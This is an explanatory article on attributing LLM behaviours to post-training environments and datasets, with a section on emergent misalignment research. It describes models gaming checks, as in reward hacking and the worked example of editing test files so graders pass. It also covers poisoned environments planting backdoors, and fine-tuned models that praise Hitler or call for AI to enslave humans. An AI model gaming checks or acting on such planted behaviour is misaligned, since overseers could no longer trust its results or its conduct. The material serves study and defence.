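# Learned behaviors that no single training environment explains

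## Training environments and what it means to trace a behavior to one

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. Training sets these numbers in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into a product that follows instructions, writes software, operates other programs and refuses some requests.

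Post-training uses many separate collections of examples and exercises, and a current model may learn from dozens of them at once. When the finished model has a habit that nobody intended, its developer wants to know which collection the habit came from. This is hard to find out because training on each collection changes the same weights.

### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers gather prompts with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. In preference training, each prompt comes with two responses, one marked as better, and the model learns to favor the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not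 use a reward model. It also generates no new responses during training, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers by fixed rules. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows a published recipe of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then this kind of reinforcement learning. The last step uses two sets of math problems and a set of instructions, and a program can check whether the instructions were followed. *WildTrace* (2026) describes post-training today as typically combining supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

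These methods differ in where their training texts come from, which matters a good deal for tracing. In supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the texts exist before training starts, and a developer can read them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes them during training. The tasks and scores come from outside the model, but its attempts also reflect whatever it learned earlier from other material.

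*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a larger recipe from the chip maker NVIDIA, with supervised fine-tuning on more than 7 million samples followed by three stages of reinforcement learning. The main stage trains on 21 environments and 37 datasets at the same time, covering math, code, science, safety, chat, long documents, puzzles and tool use. The next stage trains on real software bugs, which are kept separate because attempts at them take so long that they would hold up everything else. The last stage is RLHF. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA used to train on different tasks in separate stages and now trains on them together. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that training on the whole mixture gave stable gains, while training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks, which shows that an environment's effects extend beyond its own subject.

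### What happens inside an environment

A training environment is a set of tasks together with a program or model, called the verifier or grader, that scores the attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give several examples. One is a software repository with a bug, where the grader runs the tests and checks that they pass. Another is a copy of a spreadsheet program, where the task is to build a summary table and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. They warn that some people use "environment" to mean one software container with one task, while others use it to mean a collection of many.

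Training on an environment repeats a short cycle. In the simplest case, described in *ReSyn* (2026), the training program draws a question and has the model generate several candidate answers. The verifier gives each answer a 1 or a 0. The program then updates the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and in a longer exercise it may include many commands and the replies to them. Widely used algorithms compare rollouts on the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every rollout gets the same score.

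In the main stage of *Nemotron 3 Super*, each step generates 16 rollouts for each of 256 prompts, and all 4,096 rollouts go into a single update. NVIDIA's newer recipe, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), doubles the batch to 8,192 rollouts and sends those from each environment to that environment's own verifier or reward model. Even though the scoring is separate, a math problem and an attempted jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) can change the same weights in the same step, and no part of the network is then specific to either.

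In the newer recipe, NVIDIA makes several copies of the partly trained larger model, Super, and trains each as a specialist in software tasks, scientific reasoning, chat or vision. To combine these skills in one student model, NVIDIA has the student write responses and trains its token probabilities toward those of the specialist for that domain. The final model could therefore inherit a quirk that a specialist picked up in one environment, without any verifier having rewarded the final model for it.

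Verifiers have flaws, and models trained with reinforcement learning learn to exploit them. Earning a high score this way instead of doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of a good environment. One described models that look up a solution online, or that inspect later versions of a repository where the bug is already fixed.

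An odd behavior can come from a dataset as well as from an environment. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) notes that environments play the role in reinforcement learning that datasets play in other kinds of training, and the two can be treated together when tracing a behavior. A data source is any unit of training that a developer can include or leave out as a whole, whether an environment, a dataset or a group of examples. Deciding what belongs to a source takes some care, because data from one environment can be used in several ways. NVIDIA explains on its developer site that the scored attempts from an environment can serve as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, as preference pairs or as rollouts for reinforcement learning. To remove that environment completely, a developer has to remove its data in all three forms.

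### Why developers want to know the source

Developers usually trace a behavior to its source so that they can correct it. If they know the source, they can fix its verifier, correct its labels or drop it, and leave the rest of the training alone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), for instance, describes getting rid of a verbal tic by removing one reward signal and filtering the data. Without knowing the source, developers have cruder options, such as adding an instruction that forbids the behavior or discarding a lot of useful material.

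*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) gives a worked example from OLMo 2, an open model. The model refused certain harmful requests but sometimes complied when the same request ended with a harmless condition such as a word limit. The harmful response rate on such prompts rose from near zero before preference training to 7.6% after it. The preference data held 378,341 pairs of responses, sampled from 20 other language models and graded automatically. In some pairs, a response that complied with a harmful request was graded above one that refused. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs by how closely each one's training signal matched the change in behavior, removed the top 30,000 and retrained the model. The rate fell to 2.9%, compared with 6.7% when they removed 30,000 random pairs. When they kept the top 30,000 but swapped the labels, so that refusal counted as the better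 answer, the rate fell to 1.7%, though math performance also dropped somewhat.

Those pairs were unintended, but an attacker could plant similar ones. Barber and Denain report that a growing number of startups, along with older data-labeling companies, now sell environments to AI laboratories, and that a seller may supply the same environment to several of them. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers an attacker who has no access to the training data but can tamper with the environment in which the developer collects it, so that the developer unknowingly gathers poisoned examples. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), about 200 poisoned samples were enough to plant a hidden behavior through reinforcement learning, whatever the size of the dataset. The model's performance on its training tasks hardly changed, so ordinary progress charts would not show such an attack. If the behavior is discovered,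 tracing it to an environment also identifies the supplier, whose other products then need checking.

### Attribution and the test of removal

Attribution means estimating how much each data source contributed to a behavior of the trained model. The most direct evidence comes from a retraining ablation, which removes one source, retrains with everything else unchanged, and measures the behavior in the new model. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, judges other methods against this standard. It keeps the architecture, optimizer and evaluation fixed and matches the random seeds between runs. The measured effect depends on the training procedure as well as the data, so a source that does harm under one procedure may do none under another. By this standard, resemblance between a training example and a behavior is not enough to show that the example contributed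 to it, even if the resemblance is in the network's internal representations or in the gradients (the directions in which examples push the weights).

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, shows why the standard needs to be strict. The experiment planted a behavior with a known cause in a small model: the nonsense word "frobnitz" in a prompt should lead to the nonsense word "QZXBT" in the response. Ten supervised examples introduced the link, and reinforcement learning then gave a bonus to some of the rollouts that contained the second word. In an earlier, closely matched version of the setup, Nautiyal removed the rollouts that had received the bonus and retrained. The share of test prompts that triggered the word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing as many other rollouts changed nothing. (Those runs predate some of Nautiyal's integrity checks, and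 there were only 20 test prompts, so the sizes are rough.)

Methods that avoid retraining did much worse. Within the period when the bonus was active, several gradient-based estimators did no better than random selection at finding the responsible training steps. Over the whole run, they seemed to find these steps at more than four times the rate of chance, but so did a control that ranked steps by gradient size and ignored the behavior. The bonus had made the rewards more uneven, so more rollouts counted toward each update, and the estimators were largely picking out the steps that had trained the model.

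A single retrained model can differ from the original by luck alone. Three of Nautiyal's runs with identical settings ended with the behavior in 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. A full training run of a large model also costs too much to repeat for every suspected cause, so developers work at a smaller scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer vets data sources for the phase between pretraining and post-training. The developer briefly trains small models on a mixture of half established data and half the new source, partly to catch undesirable interactions between data and capabilities early. This test adds a source, whereas a strict ablation removes one, and it uses only one background mixture. It would probably miss a problem that arises only when another new source is also present, or only in larger models.

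### Interaction and distant generalization

Two quite different things can defeat an attempt to trace a behavior.

Training sources can interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on which others are present. Suppose a customer-service environment trains a model to look up a customer's records before it answers, and a bargaining environment trains it to press on the other side's weak points. A model trained on both begins to bring up missed payments whenever a customer asks for a refund, while a model trained on only one of them never does.

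Neither environment in this story has a faulty verifier, and there is no good answer to which of them caused the behavior. Removing either would end it, so each looks like the whole cause. When two sources are each enough to produce a behavior, removing one changes little, so neither looks like a cause. Reinforcement learning is an obvious way for interactions to arise, because it can only reward what the model already does occasionally. Without the ten earlier supervised examples, Nautiyal's bonus would have had almost nothing to reward.

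Whole environments also seem to interact. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) selects training environments for agents that work with images and text, and tries to avoid environments that duplicate or conflict with one another. The selected set improved performance on unfamiliar environments by 40.3% relative to the base model. The gain shrank to 25.3% without the control for redundancy and to 2.8% without the control for conflict. This evidence is indirect, because removing either control also changed which environments were selected, and the study measured ability rather than unwanted behavior. Still, differences this large are hard to explain if environments act independently.

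The other difficulty is distant generalization, in which a single source can be the entire cause of a behavior that looks nothing like it. Suppose an environment of railway-timetable puzzles has a verifier that only counts rows, so the model learns to fill the rows with arbitrary times. After training, the model also falsely assures people who ask about medicines that it has checked the dose with a pharmacist, which it would never have done without the timetable environment.

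The effects in this case are additive, because the timetable environment has the whole effect and the other sources have none. A method that scores each source and sums the scores could therefore describe the case exactly. Removing the timetable environment and retraining would immediately reveal it as the cause. But a developer who searched for sources resembling the behavior would find medical dialogues or examples of false reassurance instead, and would use the retraining budget on those. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broad harmful behavior, is the best-known real case of this sort.

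Searching for training data that resembles a behavior works well enough when the cause does look like the effect. In Xiao and Aranguri's case, the preference pairs responsible were harmful requests with compliant answers, and a language model found many of them just by rating the toxicity of the responses. Removing the 3,000 pairs it ranked highest cut the harmful response rate by more than half. A developer with 21 environments could in principle remove each in turn without a shortlist, but one with hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, which can be grouped in countless ways, needs a method for choosing what to remove.

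The two difficulties can occur together, since a behavior may need two sources and resemble neither. They can also be hard to tell apart. If a developer removes the most likely source, retrains and sees no change, that source may have played no part in the behavior, or it may have been one of two sources that were each sufficient to produce it.

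## How combined effects defeat removing one environment at a time

A developer with 21 environments could train a model on any of 2,097,152 combinations of them, counting the empty one. Removing one environment at a time tests only 22 of these: the full mixture and the 21 mixtures that each lack one environment. Some behaviors depend on the environments in ways that no comparison among those 22 can reveal.

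### The behavior score and its expansion

Let N be the full set of data sources and S any subset of it. The behavior score v(S) is the measured rate or strength of the behavior in a model trained on the sources in S, such as the percentage of test tasks on which the model cheats. The score with no sources, v(∅), need not be zero, because the pretrained model may already show the behavior.

As in any retraining ablation, everything but the choice of sources has to stay the same. This is hard to arrange because a developer who removes a source must either train for less time or use more of the other sources, and the two choices can give different scores. The order of training can also matter, so v(S) only makes sense under a fixed rule for ordering the sources in S. Because chance affects each run, v(S) here means the average over many runs.

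Every such function breaks down into contributions from groups of sources. Start with the score for no sources, and add the change that each source makes alone. Then add, for each pair, whatever part of their joint effect the separate effects leave unexplained, and continue with larger groups:

v(S) = the sum of c_T over every group T contained in S

For two sources A and B, the coefficients are c_∅ = v(∅), c_A = v(A) − v(∅), c_B = v(B) − v(∅) and c_AB = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅). For a larger group T, c_T adds v(U) for every subset U that leaves out an even number of T's sources and subtracts v(U) for every subset that leaves out an odd number. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* that this expansion exists for every v and that its coefficients are unique, so it assumes nothing about how training works. The coefficients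 of groups with two or more sources are the interactions, and additive attribution is exact only when all of them are zero.

The leave-one-out effect of a source i is v(N) minus the score of N without i. The full score contains every coefficient. The reduced score contains every coefficient whose group does not include i. Subtracting one from the other gives:

leave-one-out effect of i = the sum of c_T over every group T that contains i

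A leave-one-out effect is the sum of the source's own effect and every interaction it takes part in. Positive and negative terms in this sum can cancel, and an interaction between two sources counts in full toward both of their leave-one-out effects. Training on the source alone gives only its own effect, v(i) − v(∅) = c_i.

### Complementarity, redundancy and suppression

Suppose a model trained on environments A and B shows a behavior in 60% of tests, and a model trained on neither never shows it. In the formulas below, each letter is 1 if that environment was included in training and 0 if it was not.

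Under complementarity, the behavior appears only when both sources are present, so v = 60·A·B and the only nonzero coefficient is c_AB = 60. Removing either source ends the behavior, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 60 points. The two effects sum to 120, double the total. This overcounting is harmless when choosing a repair, since fixing either source works, but it makes the effects useless for dividing responsibility. It also grows with the number of necessary sources. If five sources are all necessary, their effects sum to 300.

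When two sources are redundant, either one is enough to produce the behavior, so v = 60·(A + B − A·B). The coefficients are c_A = 60, c_B = 60 and c_AB = −60. The leave-one-out effect of each source is therefore 60 − 60 = 0, even though the behavior appears in most tests.

Adding each source alone makes the opposite errors:

| | Effect of adding A alone, B alone | Sum | Effect of removing A, removing B | Sum | True total |
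|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | 0, 0 | 0 | 60, 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Either sufficient | 60, 60 | 120 | 0, 0 | 0 | 60 |

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the case in the bottom row for individual training examples. Two near-duplicates each look highly influential, but adding both to the training set has about the same effect as adding one, so summing their scores counts the overlap twice.

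At least in simple models, a single near-duplicate can offset most of the effect of deleting a training record. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment on synthetic data with records grouped into families of close relatives. It measures the loss that results from deleting one record and retraining, as a fraction of the original test error. The median was 0.326 when the deleted record had no relatives, 0.041 when one relative remained in the data, and 0.020 when fifteen did. These were small regression problems with six input variables, and environments are rarely such close copies of each other, so the numbers should not be applied to language models.

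A source can also suppress a behavior. Suppose that A alone produces the behavior at a rate of 60%, and that adding D, a set of demonstrations of careful work, reduces the rate to 20%. The rate is then v = 60·A − 40·A·D. Removing A from the full mixture lowers the rate by 20 points, a third of A's effect without D. Removing D raises it by 40 points. The leave-one-out effects, 20 and −40, sum to −20, although the two sources together raise the rate by 20 points.

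If D suppresses the behavior completely, removing A changes nothing. Nobody would be looking for a cause, because the full model does not misbehave. The behavior appears when someone later drops D to save training time, even though none of D's examples show it.

*Watch and Learn* (2026), a study of models that learn visual tasks from examples in the prompt, reports the effects of removing one training source at a time, and the small effects are hard to interpret. Under ordinary fine-tuning, only removing Triangle had a clear effect, lowering average accuracy by 10.2 points. Removing CLEVR lowered it by 1.0 point. Under a different training method, however, removing CLEVR lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, and removing any of the other sources also lowered it. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model may learn little from CLEVR, or it may learn the same thing from the other sources.

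### An example in which the effects add up correctly

In the cases so far, the leave-one-out effects sum to the wrong total, which a careful developer might notice. With three sources, the total can be right even when the sources interact.

Let A and B be software environments from different suppliers whose graders share a flaw: a model that edits the test file passes. Let C be a tool-use environment that teaches the model to find and change files anywhere on a machine. Without C, the model never reaches the test file during training, so neither grader ever rewards the trick. Without A and B, it could reach the file but would earn nothing by editing it. The behavior score is the percentage of new tasks on which the trained model edits the tests:

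v = 60·C·(A or B)

Here "A or B" is 1 if A, B or both are present. The table lists the score for all eight selections and the predictions of a linear model discussed below.

| Sources in training | True score v | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −15 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 30 |
| A, B | 0 | 15 |
| A, C | 60 | 45 |
| B, C | 60 | 45 |
| A, B, C | 60 | 60 |

Writing "A or B" as A + B − A·B gives the coefficients c_AC = 60, c_BC = 60 and c_ABC = −60, with all others zero. The leave-one-out effect of A is c_AC + c_ABC = 0, the effect of B is c_BC + c_ABC = 0, and the effect of C is c_AC + c_BC + c_ABC = 60.

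Removing C would stop the cheating, but the faults are in the graders of A and B. C is a sound environment that teaches a useful skill. A developer who takes these results to mean that C alone causes the behavior, and so drops it, loses that skill and keeps both faults. The cheating then returns as soon as some other source teaches the model to edit files.

The effects also sum to 60, the same as the total. The sum of all leave-one-out effects counts each pair coefficient twice and each triple coefficient three times, whereas the total counts each once. The sum therefore exceeds the total by the sum of the pair coefficients plus twice the sum of the triple coefficients, and so on for larger groups. Here the pairs add 120 to this excess and the triple subtracts 120, so they cancel. A sum that differs from the total proves that the sources interact, but a matching sum doesn't show whether they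 do.

Removing A and B together exposes the error, because the score then falls from 60 to 0. In general, the effect of removing two sources together is the sum of their leave-one-out effects minus every coefficient whose group contains both. For A and B this is 0 + 0 − (−60) = 60. Removing one source at a time cannot isolate the coefficients being subtracted, so the developer has to remove several together. With 21 environments there are 210 pairs to try, and if a third environment had the same flaw, removing any single pair would not reveal the cause. It helps to have a reason to suspect a particular group beforehand, such as shared grader code.

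Testing each environment by itself does no better. A model trained on A alone, B alone or C alone never edits the tests, since c_A, c_B and c_C are all zero. A developer who vetted each environment this way before buying it would approve all three. Vetting each one by adding it to established data works only if that data happens to contain C. In that case, whichever of A and B is added first raises the rate by 60 points and is blamed for the behavior, while the other appears to do nothing. Shapley values average over all orders of adding the environments and would assign 10 points each to A and B and 40 to C.

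More training runs help only if the model fitted to them can express the interaction. Suppose the developer trains on all eight selections and fits a linear model by least squares. A's coefficient is 15, the average score of the four runs with A (30) minus the average of the four without it (15). B's is also 15, C's is 45 and the intercept is −15. The fit is respectable, accounting for 73% of the variance, and it predicts the rate for the full mixture exactly. But it predicts a rate of 30% after A and B are removed, when the true rate is 0. This is its largest error, and it occurs on the one removal that would have revealed the two faulty graders. The linear model also predicts a rate of −15% for a model trained on no sources at all.

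The linear model gives A and B positive scores, so it is better than leave-one-out at identifying environments that might matter. But no set of fixed scores could correctly predict the effect of every removal. Removing A or B alone changes nothing, so both scores would have to be zero, and the model would then predict that removing both leaves the rate at 60%. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that many practical methods still add up fixed scores because searching for the most influential group by retraining takes too much computation, whereas with additive scores they can just pick the highest-scoring sources.

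### Where the objection to additive scores comes from

The objection predates current work on environments. In *Simfluence*, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) raised it about individual training examples. They pointed out that influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if an example had slightly more or less weight, divide credit evenly among redundant examples. So a hundred examples that teach the same essential fact can each rank below a single example that teaches something minor but unique. The ideal form of another method, TracIn, adds up the drops in loss (the model's error on a test example) at the steps where a training example appeared. It tends to credit whichever redundant example came earlier and to hide the value of the rest.

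They also built on earlier doubts about leave-one-out retraining itself. In 2021, Søgaard and colleagues had argued that it usually shows small or negligible changes because training examples overlap, and that reproducing its results should not be the main goal of other methods.

Guu and colleagues proposed replacing the score with a simulator of the training run. The simulator takes an ordered list of training examples and predicts the loss on a test example after every step. In their version, each step multiplies the previous loss by one number and adds another, and both numbers depend on the examples used in that step. Suppose the loss starts at 100 and two examples each halve it. Whichever comes first removes 50 points and the other removes 25, so a fixed additive score cannot describe their effects.

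They tested the simulator on fine-tuning runs of language models, fitting it to 20 runs, tuning it on two more, and predicting 10 others. With the model T0 and questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses was 0.887, compared with 0.543 for a purely additive version. The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. When they updated all the weights of T5 on a task about plausible causes and effects, the simulator reached 0.565, and a purely multiplicative version did better, at 0.672. In both tasks each run trained on only 64 examples, which is very different from training on a mixture of environments. The results support the claim that additivity fails in practice, but they do not show that this simulator is the right replacement.

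Guu and colleagues' simulator also cannot represent effects that require several sources together, although it can represent redundancy. They give the example of a model that learns from one text that Paris is in France and from another that France is in Europe. The two texts together may be enough for it to learn that Paris is in Europe, though neither is enough alone. In the three-source example, the simulator could handle the overlap between A and B but not the need for C.

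### Interaction depends on the scale

The two examples that each halve the loss interact when we measure the loss itself, because together they reduce it from 100 to 25, while two separate drops of 50 would reduce it to 0. With the same training, they don't interact when we measure the logarithm of the loss, because each example then subtracts the same amount whether or not the other is present.

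With rates, too, whether two sources interact depends on the scale used. Suppose a model shows a behavior in 2% of tests when trained on neither source, in 10% when trained on either one alone, and in about 38% when trained on both. Each source alone adds 8 points, so additive effects would give 18%, and the interaction is positive, at about 20 points. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. They are 1 to 49 for a rate of 2% and 1 to 9 for 10%, so each source alone multiplies the odds by 49/9, or about 5.4. Multiplying the starting odds by this factor twice gives 49 to 81, which is a rate of 37.7%. The effects therefore add in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and there is no interaction on that scale. In ratios of rates, each source alone multiplies the rate by five, so the expected rate for both is 50% and the interaction is negative.

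In epidemiology, *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) states that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on some scale. If they don't interact when effects are measured as differences between rates, they do when effects are measured as ratios, and vice versa. A report of an interaction between two environments therefore has to name the scale, because otherwise it conveys little beyond the fact that both have an effect.

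Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive, which is impossible when an effect reverses direction. In one large British study, for example, a type of hormone therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a lower risk in obese women. The interactions in the three-source example are not removable either, because each source alone leaves the score unchanged. The separate effects are therefore zero on any scale, and adding them cannot produce a change in the score.

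Exact zeros are an idealization, however, and small departures from them matter a good deal. If a behavior occurs at a rate of 0.1% with neither source, 3.7% with either one alone and 60% with both, the effects look almost purely complementary in percentage points but are additive in log-odds. A developer who finds a weak effect from each source and a strong one from both has therefore not yet shown that the sources have any special effect together, because two independent effects on the log-odds would produce the same pattern.

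Differences in the rate itself are usually the right measure for deciding what to remove, since they correspond to numbers of bad outcomes. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither asbestos exposure nor a smoking habit, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.5% with both. Removing asbestos would therefore prevent about 36 cases per thousand smokers and about 6 per thousand non-smokers, which favors clearing smokers' homes first. Comparing ratios would favor non-smokers' homes instead, because asbestos multiplied the risk by about 6 among non-smokers and by less than 5 among smokers.

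For the two sources, where the behavior's rate is 2% with neither, 10% with either alone and 38% with both, the benefit of removing one also depends on whether the other stays. Removing either from the full mixture prevents the behavior in about 28 tests out of 100, and then removing the other prevents it in only 8 more. The leave-one-out effects sum to 56 percentage points, but removing both sources lowers the rate by only 36. Leave-one-out effects in percentage points are therefore not safe to add, even when the sources' effects are additive on another scale, as they are here in log-odds.

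Log-odds are still useful for fitting the model. A model fitted on that scale cannot predict a rate below 0% or above 100%, and it may need fewer interaction terms. The developer can convert its predictions back to rates before deciding anything. According to *Annual Research Review*, a paper on neurodevelopmental disorders, differences in rates are acceptable for public health, but a multiplicative scale is preferable for studying mechanisms in which an early factor creates a vulnerability and later factors act on it. Post-training can also work in stages, as when supervised examples introduce a habit and reinforcement learning then amplifies it.

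For very rare behaviors, a ratio can show a change that is invisible on a chart in percentage points, such as a fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. But the difference in rates shows how many incidents that fall prevents, which is 9,000 if people use the model ten million times. The ratio would be the same if incidents had fallen from ten to one.

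## Broad misbehavior learned from narrow data

A behavior can be hard to trace even when no sources interact, because what a model learns can generalize to situations very different from its training data. In emergent misalignment, the best-known case, training a model on one narrow dataset leads to harmful behavior on many subjects that the dataset never mentions.

### The insecure-code experiment

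Betley, Evans and colleagues found the effect by chance in early 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming exchanges. In each one, a user asks for simple Python code and receives code with a security flaw and no warning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the work, Evans (2025) calls this behavior malicious because the user might run the code.

The researchers then asked the model neutral questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money fast or which historical figures it found inspiring. Some answers recommended fraud, praised Hitler or said AI should enslave humans. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

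The researchers trained comparison models to narrow down the cause. A model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. In an educational version of the dataset, the users asked for insecure code and gave a reason. A model trained on this version also showed no misalignment, even though the responses were identical to the originals, so insecure code alone is not enough either. The misalignment seems to come from giving insecure code to users who did not ask for it. The researchers also trained a jailbroken model, which complies with harmful requests. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the neutral questions, while the insecure-code model gave many and still refused most harmful requests.

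Models trained on only 500 different examples of flawed code showed little misalignment. When the flawed code appeared only after a trigger in the user's message, the misalignment also appeared only with the trigger. Evans describes another dataset that caused misalignment, which contained only number sequences, including numbers such as 666, from a model instructed to be evil. The misalignment showed up when the researchers put their questions in a format similar to the training prompts.

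### How far the result holds

Turner, Soligo and colleagues soon produced clearer examples. In the best open model from the original study, only 6% of answers were misaligned and a third of all answers were incoherent. Turner and Soligo's team fine-tuned open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on three datasets they had built of bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Up to 40% of these models' answers were misaligned, and nearly all their answers were coherent. Researchers use the term "model organisms", borrowed from laboratory animals, for models they deliberately give a problem in order to study it.

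*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that insecure code has a much less general effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They then had each model complete 240 sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun. GPT-4o reproduced the original result. Only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a significant difference between the insecure and secure versions with both random seeds. Three more showed it with one seed.

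Training on bad medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models significantly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that reckless advice about patients overlaps with their test items on safety and harm, so some of the misaligned answers are close to what the models were trained on. Larger models were more susceptible to both datasets. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern. It tested four large models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, and found that training on insecure code lowered alignment in all of them.

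When the misalignment appears during training is less clear. In the runs where insecure code caused it, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. They conclude that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping early. Evans reports that the gap between insecure and secure models opens very early and widens gradually. Both could be true, since a test with a limited number of samples can miss a small gap at first. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides less support for early stopping. It reports that none of 29 learning schedules, tested on one model and dataset, combined similar or lower training loss with better broad alignment. This does not directly contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because loss can keep falling after a model has mastered a task by other measures.

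### The persona explanation

The leading explanation is that narrow training strengthens a persona, a character with consistent traits, that the model already represents. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people, including malicious ones. A malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to give a novice insecure code without comment. Each training update is meant to make such examples more probable, and strengthening the malicious persona does that. It also makes the model more likely to show the persona's other traits.

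A simplified calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose a response comes from a helpful character with probability 99.9% and from a malicious one with probability 0.1%, and the malicious character puts flaws into simple code 50 times as often as the helpful one. By Bayes' rule, each flawed response multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to about 1 to 20 after one example, and reach 2.5 to 1 after two. If the user asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it and the odds would not change, which would explain the result with the educational dataset. Networks do not learn by Bayes' rule, and even 500 examples had little effect in the experiment, so the calculation indicates only the direction of the effect.

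It does not explain why the model becomes malicious in general, since a character that is malicious only about code would fit the training data just as well. Evans suggests that nothing in the examples discourages general malice, because all of them are compatible with it and none rewards good behavior on other subjects.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. To widen the range of training data, they first had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in eight domains, from car maintenance to law. Each question came with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers from any one domain caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. After training on subtly wrong health advice, 61.5% of responses to the test questions were misaligned,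 compared with 17.7% after training on insecure code. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect does not depend on undoing that training.

They then compared the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, before and after fine-tuning. Activations are hard to interpret directly, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks them down into a small number of active features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most on the test questions and steered with each one, adding it to the original model's activations or subtracting it from those of a misaligned model. Ten of these features affected misalignment most strongly.

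Wang and colleagues interpreted these features by looking at the texts that activate them most. The strongest feature, which they call the toxic persona, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a role. Several others activate on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made 57% of its responses misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in its activation during fine-tuning also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in all the domains.

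The researchers chose the features for their power to steer misalignment, so the steering succeeded partly because of that selection. The more informative findings are that the same features worked across models trained on different datasets, and that the texts that activate them most strongly often involve a character or a tone. But no single feature reproduced the full pattern of behavior in any fine-tuned model. For example, most models trained on wrong advice made factual errors in more than 80% of the relevant tests, while steering with the toxic persona feature caused none. Steering with a sarcasm feature did cause some.

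Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The grader rewarded wrong answers in one of four domains. Training in several of these domains caused broad misalignment, and the effect was stronger in a version of the model without safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates thousands of harmful responses, so it could pick up much of the character of the model that wrote them. In reinforcement learning, it receives only a score for each response it writes. If so little information is enough to cause broad misalignment, the original model is probably easy to change in this way. Some of the misaligned models mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT" in their reasoning.

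The change is also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each lowered its misalignment from 17.7% to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered misalignment to 0.5%. If the model had learned many separate bad habits, correcting one domain should not have removed the rest so quickly.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found overlap in the network's components too. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each on one of the three bad-advice datasets from Turner, Soligo and colleagues. In each copy, they ranked the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, by how far each head pushed the activations toward the average pattern of a misaligned response. Three heads were in the top five in all three copies.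 The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned responses | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

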